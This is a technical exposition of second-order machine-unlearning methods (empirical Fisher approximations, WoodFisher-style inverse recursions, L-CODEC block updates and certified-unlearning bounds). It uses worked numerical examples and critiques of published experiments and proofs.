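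Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, used this formula on neural networks to choose which weights to prune, meaning to set to zero so that the network becomes smaller. The calculation starts from λI, a small multiple of the identity whose inverse is I/λ, and then adds the training gradients one by one:

F̂ᵢ⁻¹ = F̂ᵢ₋₁⁻¹ − (F̂ᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢ)(F̂ᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢ)ᵀ / (n + gᵢᵀF̂ᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢ)

A least-squares fit with a single weight illustrates the recursion. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the residuals (prediction minus label) are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. Each gradient is the input times the residual, so the gradients are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. They sum to zero because the weight minimizes the training loss. With λ = 0.01, the inverse starts at 100, and the three gradients lower it to 75, then 37.5, then 17.6. Computing 1 / (0.01 + 0.14/3) directly also gives 17.6.

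Each update takes order d² operations for d parameters, so m gradients take order md², compared with d³ for a standard inversion. Singh and Alistarh found that 100 to 400 gradients were usually enough for pruning. But a d × d matrix is still too big for most networks, so they kept only square blocks of width B along the diagonal. This reduces the time to order mdB and the memory to order dB.

The starting value λ is the damping. Without it, the recursion could not begin, and the matrix would have no inverse whenever d is larger than m, because m gradients span at most m directions. In any direction orthogonal to all the gradients, the inverse stays at 1/λ, so the developer's choice of λ sets the length of the step there. A λ of 0.0001 multiplies the forget set's gradient by 10,000 in those directions.

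### Why the step can be a hundred times too long

The least-squares example has a Hessian of 1² + 2² + 3² = 14. The empirical Fisher, summed over the same three examples, multiplies each squared input by its squared residual of 0.01, which gives 0.01 × 14 = 0.14. Dividing the gradient by 0.14 instead of 14 makes the step 100 times too long.

Suppose the fitted slope is 2 and someone deletes the third example. Retraining on the other two gives a slope of 1.94, and so does the exact Newton step. On those two examples, the Hessian is 5 but the empirical Fisher is 0.05. Using the empirical Fisher therefore makes the step 6 instead of 0.06 and changes the slope to −4, even though the data trend upward.

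In the coin example, replacing the Hessian with the empirical Fisher hardly matters. After one head is deleted, the 59 remaining heads have a squared gradient of 0.16 each and the 40 tails 0.36 each. These add up to 23.84, and the Hessian is 23.76, so the step misses the retrained value by 0.00003, the same as the Newton step.

The two examples differ in whether the model's assumed uncertainty matches its actual errors. The coin model gives heads a probability of 0.6, and 60% of the tosses were heads. Squared-error loss corresponds to assuming errors with a standard deviation of 1, but the actual errors in the example are 0.1. If they had been about 1, the empirical Fisher would have been about 14.

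A classifier that fits its training data nearly perfectly has the same problem. Suppose it gives one of two labels a probability of 0.99 on each of 100 examples. Their total curvature with respect to the log-odds is 100 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99. If the classifier is calibrated, it is wrong on one of the 100. That example contributes 0.98 to the empirical Fisher and the other 99 together contribute 0.01, so the total is again 0.99. If the network has memorised all 100 labels, the total is 0.01 and the step is 99 times too long.

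According to Kunstner and colleagues, the empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher and the Hessian at the minimum of the loss if the model can represent the real distribution of labels and there is enough data for its capacity. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for large networks, which can fit almost any training set. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a match. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher matched the true Fisher for a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy but not for misspecified models with at least 85%.

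They also dispute the usual reason for avoiding the true Fisher, that it takes too long to compute. Drawing one label per example from the model's predictions and using its gradient takes the same computation as using the training label, and it gives an unbiased estimate. But the estimate is noisy for a confident network. If the model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.99, only about one draw in a hundred produces an unlikely label. Those draws carry most of the information, and a few hundred gradients would include only a few of them.

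Singh and Alistarh reply that individual gradients did not vanish in their trained networks. On a small image classifier, the Hessian and the empirical Fisher had visibly similar patterns even after one epoch, and differed mainly in scale. A developer pruning a network can ignore the scale when finding the weights that matter least, but unlearning depends on the length of the step, so the scale has to be estimated separately.

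A single correction factor can't always restore the right step size. Suppose the least-squares model has a second weight with its own three examples, which have the same inputs as the first weight's but residuals five times as large. The Hessian is 14 for both weights, but the empirical Fisher is 0.14 for the first and 3.5 for the second. Multiplying the step by 0.01 corrects it for the first weight but leaves it 25 times too short for the second.

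### Removing faces and image classes

Peste, Alistarh and Lampert (2021), in *SSSE*, used the recursion for unlearning. Their method computes the inverse once, on the full training set, and stores it. A deletion then needs only the gradients of the examples to be removed:

w_new = w + (c / (n − k)) · F̂⁻¹ Σ gᵢ

where the sum runs over the k deleted examples and c is a scale factor. Like the influence function, the method uses the curvature of the full dataset, forget set included.

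Peste and colleagues search for the c that brings the updated model's behaviour on the deleted examples closest to a retrained model's. This requires the retraining the developer wanted to avoid, so they suggest retraining once, for a trial deletion, and reusing that c for later requests. They assume that c depends on the matrix and not on the request.

They tested this first on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, using linear classifiers on features from a fixed face-recognition network. They deleted every training image of someone wearing eyeglasses. On the deleted images, average accuracy was 90.05% for the original model, 87.20% for the retrained model and 87.94% for the updated model, so the update covered about three quarters of the gap between the original and retrained models. The best c was close to 1, which fits the calibration condition because these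 classifiers make about as many errors on the training data as on new photographs. The same update with the exact Hessian came slightly closer to retraining and needed no scale factor.

The results were less favourable for the weights. When Peste and colleagues removed an attribute completely, the updated weights were about as far from the retrained weights as from the original ones. By the triangle inequality, the remaining distance was then at least half the distance before the update. The update would therefore reduce the Gaussian noise needed to hide that distance by at most a factor of two, whereas the Newton step reduced the noise by a factor of 600 for a single coin toss.

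They also trained ResNet-20, a network with about 270,000 weights, on the ten image classes of CIFAR-10. Blocks of 70,000 weights kept about a quarter of the interactions between weights and required storing about 19 billion numbers. With a well-chosen c, the update came closer to the retrained network's accuracy than one step of gradient ascent on the deleted images did. It also did better than Golatkar and colleagues' diagonal noise, which in this test could not both erase the images and keep the network accurate.

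Deleting half a class worked less well than deleting all of it. The updated network misclassified the deleted images more often than the retrained one did. Peste and colleagues suggest that the gradient from a random half of a class points in much the same direction as the gradient from the whole class, and nothing else in the update reflects that the other half remains. The best c was also different, which weakens the case for tuning c once and reusing it.

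The method adds no noise, and Peste and colleagues claim no certificate. They prove that the Hessian and the empirical Fisher are nearly proportional for a linear classifier that predicts every training example correctly and with equal confidence. Real classifiers are more confident on some examples than others. With two labels, the Hessian is 99 times the empirical Fisher for an example predicted correctly with probability 0.99, and 1.5 times for one predicted correctly with probability 0.6.

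Others drop the interactions again to save memory. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) keeps only the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, on the grounds that the other entries tend to be smaller by a factor of about √d. But each row has about d of these entries, so together they can still outweigh the diagonal. With d = 10,000 weights, interactions that are each 1% of the diagonal entry add up to about 100 times that entry if they all have the same sign, and a step along the direction in which they add up would be about 100 times too long. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, so the size of the entries alone doesn't show whether they can safely be dropped.

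### Fisher removal on language models

*Second-Order Information Matters* (Gu, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) applies the recursion to language models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, using blocks of only 48 weights, 1,024 gradients and a damping of λ = 1. For the smallest model, this requires storing six billion numbers, which fit on a 16-gigabyte graphics card.

They tested two methods, each using one part of the noisy Newton update. Fisher removal takes only the step, multiplied by a tuned rate of 0.00025. Their version of Fisher forgetting only adds Gaussian noise, shaped by F̂^(−1/4). The noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.0056 per weight, and adding it k times raises that only by a factor of √k.

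Because the damping is large, Fisher removal may use little of the curvature. The recursion starts the inverse at the identity and can only lower it. The smallest model has 2.6 million blocks, so even if a typical gradient had a squared length of 100, the average block's share would be 0.00004, and the inverse would barely change. The update would then be close to plain gradient ascent on the deleted text, at five times the learning rate that Gu and colleagues gave their gradient-ascent baseline. The results don't fully fit this explanation, because Fisher removal sometimes did less damage than that baseline. For example, with 256 deleted science questions and the smallest GPT-Neo model, accuracy fell by 4.4 points after Fisher removal and by 10 after gradient ascent.

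Gu and colleagues measured forgetting by exposure, which depends on how highly a model ranks a text among 1,000 unrelated passages. In the same small model, Fisher removal of 256 examples from a set of questions about everyday physics lowered the exposure of the deleted text by 4.57 bits, a fall of about 24-fold in the ranking. Retraining lowered it by 0.14 bits, a fall of about 10%. Gu and colleagues count the larger drop as a stronger result than retraining, but it overshoots the retrained model, and an unusually low rank can make a text stand out as much as an unusually high one.

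Sometimes the overshoot ruined the model. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, removing 256 examples with the Fisher method lowered the two largest models' accuracy by 57 and 61 points, while retraining changed it by about one point or less. The noise-only method lowered their accuracy by two or three points and reduced exposure by about a tenth of a bit, compared with 1.2 bits for retraining.

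In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned the smallest models on medical transcripts or Enron emails, then prompted them with the first ten tokens of 128 training texts. The table shows how many of the texts GPT-Neo still reproduced.

| Method | Medical texts reproduced | Time | Emails reproduced | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 16 | | 20 | |
| Retraining | 0 | 56,900 s | 0 | 50,500 s |
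| Gradient ascent | 8 | 4 s | 9 | 23 s |
| Fisher removal | 4 | 1,570 s | 5 | 1,100 s |
| Noise only | 8 | 1,570 s | 8 | 1,100 s |

Fisher removal left a quarter of the memorised texts in place. On the medical data, it took about a thirty-sixth of the time retraining did. The method rebuilds the inverse for every batch of deleted text because the weights have changed, so its running time depends on the size of the forget set and not on the retained data. On the two smallest datasets, of a few thousand examples, it took almost as long as retraining.

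Gu and colleagues do not claim a certificate and note that none exists for non-convex models of this kind. They cite a theoretical result in which the divergence from retraining falls to zero, but it assumes a quadratic loss and the exact Hessian. It would therefore apply to their method only if the empirical Fisher matched the Hessian.

### Reusing one deletion for the next

Sherman-Morrison can also take an example out of a matrix. Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, use it when a request arrives to delete an example x that resembles an earlier deletion z. They approximate z's share of the Hessian by the outer product of its loss gradient, which is the empirical Fisher of a single example, and subtract it. If the gradient of x is about α times the gradient of z, where α is the correlation between the two inputs, the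 algebra reduces to rescaling the previous step:

w_x = w_z + ((α + 1) / (1 − s)) · (w_z − w)

Here w is the original model, w_z is the model after z's deletion, and s = gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is z's gradient and H includes damping. Thakur and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 without damping, the largest curvature was about 10¹³ times the smallest, so ordinary computer arithmetic would lose nearly all its precision. With damping of λ = 0.01, the ratio was about 50,000.

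The rule takes 2 milliseconds per deletion on a housing-price dataset, 82 times faster than a standard influence update. But that dataset has only eight features, so the exact Hessian is small enough for a laptop to invert almost instantly.

The factor α + 1 also looks wrong. If we delete two heads from the coin's 100 tosses, α is 1. Retraining on the remaining 58 heads and 40 tails gives log-odds of 0.372, but the rule gives 0.355 because its second step is about twice as long as it should be. The extra 1 comes from how Thakur and colleagues estimate the change in the gradient of x after the first deletion. They multiply the parameter change by the Hessian of the whole dataset, when they should use only the Hessian of x. Using α alone gives 0.372. The factor also ignores labels, because α compares only inputs. If the second toss deleted is a tail, retraining raises the log-odds to 0.414,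 but the rule still lowers them to 0.355.

Accuracy is a poor test for errors like this, because removing one image out of 50,000 hardly changes a network's predictions. The errors show up over longer sequences of deletions. On CIFAR-10, a score for how closely the accuracies match those of a retrained network fell from 0.92 after five deletions to 0.60 after fifty. An attack that guesses whether an image was in the forget set succeeded 66% of the time, more often than against either of the two other methods compared.

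Thakur and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between their rule and the standard influence update. The proof doesn't need the empirical Fisher to match the Hessian, but the bound doesn't cover the distance to a retrained model. They add no noise and give no (ε, δ) certificate.

### A certificate that needs the match

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, do claim one. In decentralised federated learning, participants train on their own data and exchange models only with their neighbours, so a deleted example's influence spreads through the network. The participant that deletes data computes a Newton correction from its retained examples, adds Gaussian noise and passes the noisy correction on. Each of the N participants then adds 1/N of that correction to its model.

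The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and the exact Hessian, and uses the residual bound of Sekhari and colleagues to set the noise. To save memory, Wu and colleagues then replace the Hessian with the empirical Fisher. They state that the guarantee carries over because the two matrices are equal at the minimum of the participant's loss.

In the least-squares example, the two matrices differ by a factor of 100 at the minimum. The noise rule makes the problem worse, because the noise it adds is proportional to the fastest rate at which the curvature can change. For least squares that rate is zero, so the rule would add no noise to an update that moved the slope to −4 instead of 1.94. The certificate therefore covers the exact-Hessian version, but it covers the empirical-Fisher version only where somebody has shown that the matrices agree.

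The noise is also too small in the case the proof considers, where every participant deletes data. Each final model then contains the average of N independent noise vectors. Averaging divides the standard deviation by √N, but the bound on the residual stays the same. With ten participants, the noise in each model has about a third of the standard deviation that the Gaussian mechanism requires.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, ten participants each deleted a random 10% of their data, followed by one round of fine-tuning. The whole procedure took about 97% less time than retraining. Logistic regression on handwritten digits, the one convex model they tested, reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for retraining. The proof doesn't cover the ResNet-18 they tested on CIFAR-10, which reached 55.3% against 59.0% for retraining when the participants' data were alike, and 45.1% against 51.7%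 when they were not.

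## Updating only a selected block of parameters: L-CODEC

The empirical Fisher approximates the curvature of all the weights and takes little computation. A developer can instead estimate the ordinary Hessian for a few weights and freeze the rest. With p selected weights, the Newton step needs only a p × p matrix, however large the network is. Guo and colleagues did this by updating only the last layer. L-CODEC (2022) chooses a new group of weights for each deleted example and can take them from any layer.

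### What freezing the other weights costs

Suppose a model has two weights, the Hessian of its retained loss is [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and the gradient is (1, 0). The Newton step subtracts (0.667, −0.333) from the weights. A developer who updates only the first weight divides that weight's gradient, 1, by its curvature, 2, and subtracts (0.5, 0). The difference between the two steps is half as long as the full step, an error of 50%. If the off-diagonal entries are 0.1 instead of 1, the full step is (0.501, −0.025) and the error falls to 5%.

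The second weight's gradient is zero at first, but lowering the first weight by 0.5 changes that gradient to −0.5, so the second weight is no longer at its best value. The full step moves both weights and ends with a gradient of zero.

Freezing weights does not affect the update if the full Newton step would have left them unchanged, because the smaller system then gives the other weights exactly the same update as the full system. A developer who had the full step could select the weights it moves most, but the developer wants to avoid computing that step, so the selection has to rely on something that takes less computation.

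### How L-CODEC selects weights

*Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians* (Mehta, Pal and colleagues, 2022) builds on the observation that different parts of a trained network tend to respond to different kinds of input. It assumes that for any group of training examples, only a subset of the weights matters, and the others carry no further information about the network's output on those examples. The method searches for that subset separately for each deleted example.

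The method first makes many noisy copies of the example, 1,000 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments and 100 for a large face-recognition network. In the README of *LCODEC deep unlearning*, the code that Mehta and colleagues released, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and each copy keeps the example's label. The method runs each copy through the network and records the loss and the activation of every unit. The weights that feed one unit form a slice, and the method selects or freezes whole slices.

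The selection uses CODEC, a coefficient by the statisticians Azadkia and Chatterjee. CODEC estimates how much of the variation in one quantity a second quantity explains when a third is already known. The selection procedure, L-FOCI, starts with the unit whose activation explains the most variation in the loss. It then repeatedly adds the unit that explains the most of what remains, and stops when no other unit adds anything. If the loss depends on units A and B, and unit C always copies A, L-FOCI picks A and B but not C, because C explains nothing more about the loss once A is known.

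CODEC compares each sample with its nearest neighbours, which is very slow when many samples have the same value. L-CODEC, a version of CODEC, breaks these ties by adding noise smaller than any gap between different values, so the order of those values doesn't change.

Next, the method estimates the Hessian of the selected weights by finite differences, dividing the change in the gradient by the change in the weights. It uses gradients stored during the last two epochs of training. Two snapshots contain little information about curvature because they only show how the gradient changed along a single line. For p weights, this gives p equations for a matrix with p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries. With 5,000 weights, that is 5,000 equations for 12.5 million unknowns.

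The method then subtracts the deleted example's share of the curvature to get H_P, the Hessian of the selected weights on the retained data, and takes a Newton step in those weights:

w_P,new = w_P + H_P⁻¹ f_P / (n − 1)

Here f_P is the deleted example's gradient for the selected weights and n is the number of training examples. All other weights keep their old values. Finally, Mehta and colleagues add Gaussian noise using Sekhari and colleagues' rule.

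### What the selection saves

Mehta and colleagues replace the order d³ operations of a full inversion with order

md + dm·log m + p³

for m noisy copies. The first term covers the forward passes, the second the selection and the third the inversion of the small matrix.

A ResNet-50 image network has about 24 million parameters, so d³ is roughly 10²². With 1,000 copies and 5,000 selected weights, the three terms add up to about 4 × 10¹¹, roughly 35 billion times less than d³. The actual amount of computation is somewhat higher, because L-FOCI goes through the remaining units again for every slice it adds.

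Memory limits the size of the block. Mehta and colleagues note that an inverse Hessian for 50,000 parameters takes up over 10 gigabytes. In the face-recognition network, one layer has 25,088 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so each output's slice contains 25,088 weights. Three such slices would need a matrix of about 23 gigabytes.

### Experiments from digits to faces

Mehta and colleagues began with logistic regression on MNIST digits, where they could compute the full Hessian. They removed 1,000 random images using the full Hessian, the slices chosen by L-FOCI, or a random selection of the same size. The gradient on a deleted image was larger after the L-FOCI update than after the random one, so L-FOCI finds weights that matter more to that image's loss. But a large gradient on a deleted image doesn't mean that the model is close to a retrained one, because a retrained model would still classify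 most ordinary digits correctly and have a small gradient on them.

A second experiment compared the method with retraining after every removal, on an MNIST subset with 1,000 images per class. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the method could remove a large share of the images before validation accuracy dropped by more than a few percent. Stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, allowed more removals. In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, the retrained networks' accuracy dipped whenever the removals left a single image in the final training batch. This disrupts batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using the statistics of the batch.

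Mehta and colleagues also removed 1,000 random images from several standard CIFAR-10 networks, which are too large for the full Hessian. Networks with higher initial accuracy usually tolerated more removals. The researchers suggest that networks that generalise well have memorised less about individual images and therefore have less to forget.

For text, the researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort 110,156 contract provisions into 13 types, then removed provisions of one type. The conference version of *Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians* lists how many provisions could be removed before the model's overall score worsened.

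| ε per removal | "Governing Laws" provisions | "Terminations" provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 100 | over 100 |
| 0.01 | over 100 | over 100 |
| 0.001 | 18 | 21 |
| 0.0005 | 6 | 7 |

The noise probably sets these limits. Each removal adds noise in proportion to 1/ε, and the total after k removals grows as √k. If the model fails once the total noise reaches a certain level, halving ε should cut the number of removals to a quarter, but in the table it falls only to a third.

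These counts measure how long the model stays useful, whereas Guo and colleagues' removal budget measures how long the certificate stays valid. Here each removal has its own ε, so 100 removals at ε = 0.1 can add up to ε = 10.

The largest test used VGGFace, a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. Because of the memory limit, Mehta and colleagues updated only the slice with the strongest link to the loss, at most 25,088 weights in a network with a layer of 103 million. They removed one person's images one after another. As intended, accuracy on that person fell faster than accuracy on everyone else. The main text gives ε as 0.00001, but the appendix gives it as 0.0001.

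They also tested person re-identification, matching photographs of the same pedestrian from different cameras. On a ResNet-50, one removal took about three minutes, so removing a person's 20 photographs would take about an hour. At ε = 0.0005, performance suffered after fewer than 10 removals. At ε = 0.1, they could remove all of a person's photographs without a noticeable loss. On two smaller datasets, with about two photographs per person, L-FOCI selected many more layers and the updates changed the networks more drastically.

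An independent test was less encouraging. In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) ran L-CODEC on three networks with 25 noisy copies per example and ε = 100, a setting with very little noise. The table shows the share of deleted images that each model classified correctly, and the accuracy of an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data.

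| Network and data | Deleted images correct, original | Retrained | L-CODEC | Attack accuracy, retrained | L-CODEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.3% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 82.7% | 88.2% | 79.8% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 94.5% | 93.1% | 95.0% | 90.5% | 93.2% |

After L-CODEC, the networks classified the deleted images about as well as before. On all three networks, the attack was more accurate against L-CODEC than against any other method compared, including retraining. Zhang and colleagues built the attack from retrained models, which should make retraining the easiest method to attack.

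Without much noise, the Newton step on a few slices did little. Mehta and colleagues used far smaller values of ε in their own tests, so some of the forgetting they saw may have come from noise in the weights most involved in the deleted images.

### Does the guarantee hold?

Mehta and colleagues state an (ε, δ) guarantee for deep networks. The guarantee depends first on the assumption that the unselected weights don't matter. L-FOCI's test of this assumption can mislead because it identifies the units that help to predict the loss near the deleted example, and these may not contain the weights that retraining would change.

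We can see the difference by giving the coin model two weights, u and v, whose sum is the log-odds. A tiny penalty on large weights makes them equal, so both are 0.2027 after training on 60 heads and 40 tails. Retraining without one head gives 0.1943 for both. The two weights affect the prediction identically, so a conditional independence test selects only one to update. Updating u alone moves it to 0.1859 and leaves v at 0.2027.

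The sum is now 0.3886, which matches the retrained prediction, but the weights are still about 0.012 from the retrained weights, the same as before the update. The update has corrected the predictions without reducing the noise needed to hide the deletion. Large networks have a lot of this redundancy, which is also why you can't detect the problem by measuring accuracy on the deleted examples.

In a lemma, Mehta and colleagues bound how much worse the block update is than the full one. They compare the gradients that the two updates leave on the retained data, and claim that the difference shrinks as 1/n². In the proof, they argue that a change in one layer barely affects the next, because the first-order effect vanishes once training has converged.

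Convergence doesn't make that effect vanish. At a minimum of the loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is zero, but the term in the proof is the derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input. That is zero only if the output doesn't depend on the input, in which case updating the layer before it couldn't change the network's predictions. The proof also sets the frozen weights' gradient on the retained data to zero at the start, which assumes that these weights need no unlearning. Without these two steps, the gradient left in the frozen weights is generally of order 1/n.

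Noise scaled to an error of order 1/n² may not hide an error of order 1/n. Suppose the constants in Sekhari and colleagues' bound all equal 1. Deleting one of 100,000 examples can then move the minimum by up to 0.00001, and their bound on the error after a full Newton step is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the frozen weights account for 1% of the movement, the block update leaves an error 500 times the bound. With noise scaled to the bound at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, that error is about 50 standard deviations, so anyone who knows the retrained model can detect it.

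The main theorem treats the method as block coordinate descent, which minimises a loss by adjusting one group of variables at a time and works if it runs for long enough. In the two-weight example, alternating between the weights moves them to (0.5, 0), (0.5, −0.25), (0.625, −0.25), (0.625, −0.3125) and so on towards (0.667, −0.333). But Mehta and colleagues' printed algorithm makes only one update per deleted example, which corresponds to stopping at (0.5, 0).

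The theorem also requires every slice to have a nonzero chance of being selected. The proof derives this from the random noise on the inputs, which can in principle take any value. For a unit unrelated to the loss near the deleted example, that chance may be so small that the algorithm would never select it in practice.

The proof also assumes convexity, since it reduces unlearning to linear least squares and then applies a result of Sekhari and colleagues for strongly convex losses. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a network's Hessian can have negative curvature at the end of training, and they rely on weight decay and damping to correct this. Weight decay of 0.01, the value in most of their experiments, adds 0.01 to the curvature in every direction, so it corrects only negative curvature smaller than 0.01 in magnitude. Zhang and colleagues call the convexity assumption unrealistic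 for deep networks.

The last problem is where the noise is added. Mehta and colleagues mention the noise in one sentence, as part of the update to the selected weights, and the last line of their algorithm sets all the unselected weights to their old values. The README of *LCODEC deep unlearning* explains the noise on the inputs but doesn't mention noise on the weights.

If noise is added only to the selected slices, the frozen weights stay identical to those of the model trained on the deleted example. Retraining would have changed them at least slightly, so they are still evidence of the deletion, like weight 7 in the linear model at the beginning, whatever ε is used for the selected weights. If noise is added to all the weights, it must also be large enough to mask the full distance that retraining would have moved the frozen ones, which the rule of Sekhari and colleagues doesn't account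 for.

The VGGFace experiment makes the first possibility more likely. With 262,200 images, weight decay of 0.01 as the only curvature, ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.01 and the other constants at 1, the rule gives noise with a standard deviation of about 9 per weight. With the appendix's value of ε, the standard deviation is still about 0.9. Most weights in a trained network are far smaller, so adding this much noise to every weight would destroy the model. Either the constants were much smaller than 1 or noise was not added to most of the network.

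Mehta and colleagues say that their method can't guarantee perfect forgetting and needs additional validation. In the appendix they report a failed attempt to use K-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature as a Kronecker product of two small matrices. Unlearning MNIST images with K-FAC produced no observable change in validation metrics, while L-CODEC did change the same network. This is weak evidence against K-FAC, since retraining without a few digits would hardly change those metrics either.

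### Choosing by sharpness

Later work replaced the independence test with simpler signals. In *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025) use the diagonal of the Hessian, which takes time proportional to the number of weights. They argue for updating the weights with the smallest diagonal entries, where the loss is flattest. The inverse Hessian gives these weights the longest steps, and the paper's authors expect the updates to be harder to reverse by further training.

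The paper is inconsistent about this rule. Its abstract and description of the experiments refer to the largest diagonal values, but its argument and reported results favour the smallest.

They tested the rule on training sets with wrong labels, using one step of the first-order update by Warnecke and colleagues. The Hessian is therefore used only to choose which layer to update. In a four-layer MNIST network, updating the layer with the smallest average Hessian diagonal raised test accuracy the most. On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 of the 50,000 labels changed at random, updating the chosen layer of a ResNet-18 gave 86.7% test accuracy, compared with 85.2% for the last layer and 84.0% for fine-tuning all the weights on clean data. With 5,000 wrong labels, the figures were 85.6%, 84.3% and 83.0%.

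The gains over the last layer are one to two points, with standard deviations of around one point. The comparison did not include a retrained network, so the results show that the update repairs some of the damage from wrong labels, but not how close it comes to retraining.

The rule has two weaknesses as an approximation to the Newton step. First, a diagonal step divides each weight's gradient by its curvature, so a flat weight with no gradient doesn't need updating. Second, the diagonal misses flat combinations of weights, as it did in Fisher forgetting. For example, in the coin model with two weights, raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss.

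### Choosing attention heads and filters

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the natural blocks are attention heads, which combine information from different words, and the filters (units) of the feed-forward layers. The language model BERT-base has 110 million weights but only about 37,000 of these blocks. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* assigns each block a 1 if the update may change it and a 0 if it stays frozen.

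The method expands the retained loss to second order in the switches, which gives each module a score equal to its gradient on the forget set plus half its entry in the diagonal Fisher matrix. It selects the 10% of modules with the highest scores, then makes one round of swaps within each layer, using a fuller Fisher matrix that includes interactions between the layer's modules.

The update uses only the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, so it needs no slow matrix inversion, and freezing 90% of the modules saves only some gradient calculations. The masked update is the full update with most entries set to zero, multiplied by a tuned rate. The search range for that rate was eight times higher with the mask than without it, so the weights that were still updated could move further.

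The experiments deleted 128 random training examples from each of several language tasks. The table gives the F1 scores for BERT on SQuAD v2.0, a question-answering dataset. F1 measures the overlap between predicted and correct answers.

| Update | Forget set | Retained data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 73.8 | 98.7 | 75.8 |
| All modules | 78.0 | 93.7 | 73.3 |
| Modules chosen by score | 77.4 | 93.9 | 73.6 |
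| Modules chosen by gradient size | 78.1 | 92.6 | 71.7 |

Choosing modules by score closes about a seventh of the gap to retraining on the forget set, but most of the gap on the retained data remains. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, BERT classified 110 of the 128 deleted examples correctly after each of the three updates and 109 after retraining, so this test can't distinguish the updates.

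No single layer stood out as crucial for unlearning, and selecting individual weights within the chosen modules brought no improvement. For second-order updates, test scores were best with 70% of the modules frozen and fell sharply when more than 90% were frozen.

Freezing modules helped most clearly with repeated deletion requests. When the method updated all modules, test accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.3% after one request to 83.5% after ten. Freezing 90% of the modules kept accuracy high over the same ten requests. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* attributes this to a smaller approximation error, which shrinks in proportion to the share of frozen modules. This error covers only the modules that the update changes. Freezing a module preserves its accuracy by leaving it unchanged, so the module also keeps whatever it learned from the deleted examples.

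## Certificates for whole neural networks

Freezing most of a network leaves traces of the deleted examples in the frozen weights, so a certificate has to cover every weight. The proofs for logistic regression don't apply to whole networks because they assume a loss that curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum, and a network's loss has neither property.

### Where the Newton step breaks down

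A loss with one parameter is enough to show the trouble. Let the retained loss be

L(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2

It has minima at −1 and 1 and a peak between them at 0. The gradient is w³ − w and the curvature is 3w² − 1, which is negative between about −0.58 and 0.58.

Suppose the trained parameter is 0.3 when a deletion request arrives. The loss falls to the right, towards the minimum at 1, but the curvature at 0.3 is −0.73, and dividing by a negative number reverses the step. The Newton step therefore moves the parameter to −0.07, near the top of the hill. If the parameter is 0.58 instead, the curvature is positive but very small, at 0.009. The step then points the right way but has a length of 42, when the minimum is only 0.42 away.

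The two minima also make the result of training depend on where it starts. With the same data, gradient descent on this loss ends at 1 if it starts at 0.1 and at −1 if it starts at −0.1. Real networks have far more equivalent minima, since swapping two hidden units together with their connections doesn't change any prediction. The certificates for convex models rely on the distance to the retrained model, but for a network that distance depends on which retraining run the developer compares against.

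In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) computed the full Hessian of a small image classifier to show how common flat directions are in trained networks. The classifier had 20,728 weights and was trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Many of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure curvature along its principal directions, were zero or close to it, and the number of directions with any curvature fell during training.

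They then deleted 80% of the training images and tried two standard repairs, the pseudoinverse and damping. The pseudoinverse skips directions with exactly zero curvature and inverts the rest, so it still multiplies the gradient by a million where the curvature is 0.000001. Damping of 0.001 multiplies the gradient by up to 1,000 in every flat direction. The pseudoinverse updates had an average length of 3,709, and the damped updates 839. Both methods left the classifier with about 9% test accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes, while retraining gave 84.9%.

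### Keeping every network inside a ball

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the independent test of L-CODEC, changed the training and the Newton step so that a bound holds without convexity. During training, they shrink the weight vector back to length C whenever it grows longer. The weights of the original and retrained networks are therefore at most 2C apart, whichever minimum each network reaches.

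To compute the step, they add a damping term λ to the Hessian. λ has to exceed the network's largest curvature in absolute value, which makes the curvature positive in every direction. In the one-parameter example, λ = 1 raises the curvature at 0.3 from −0.73 to 0.27. The step then moves the parameter from 0.3 to 1.31, which is in the right direction but past the minimum at 1.

An undamped step would land exactly on the retrained model if the curvature were constant. If the two models are a distance D apart, changes in curvature add at most MD²/2 to the error before the division by the curvature, where M is the fastest rate at which the curvature can change. Damping adds at most λD. Dividing by the smallest damped curvature and setting D = 2C gives

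Δ = 2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min)

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the undamped Hessian.

The two networks are at most 2C apart before the Newton step, and this bound is below 2C only if λ_min exceeds MC. With M = 1 and C = 20, the loss would need a curvature above 20 in every direction, but trained networks have almost no curvature in many directions. When λ_min is MC or less, the developer gets a certificate at least as good by skipping the Newton step and adding noise to the original network.

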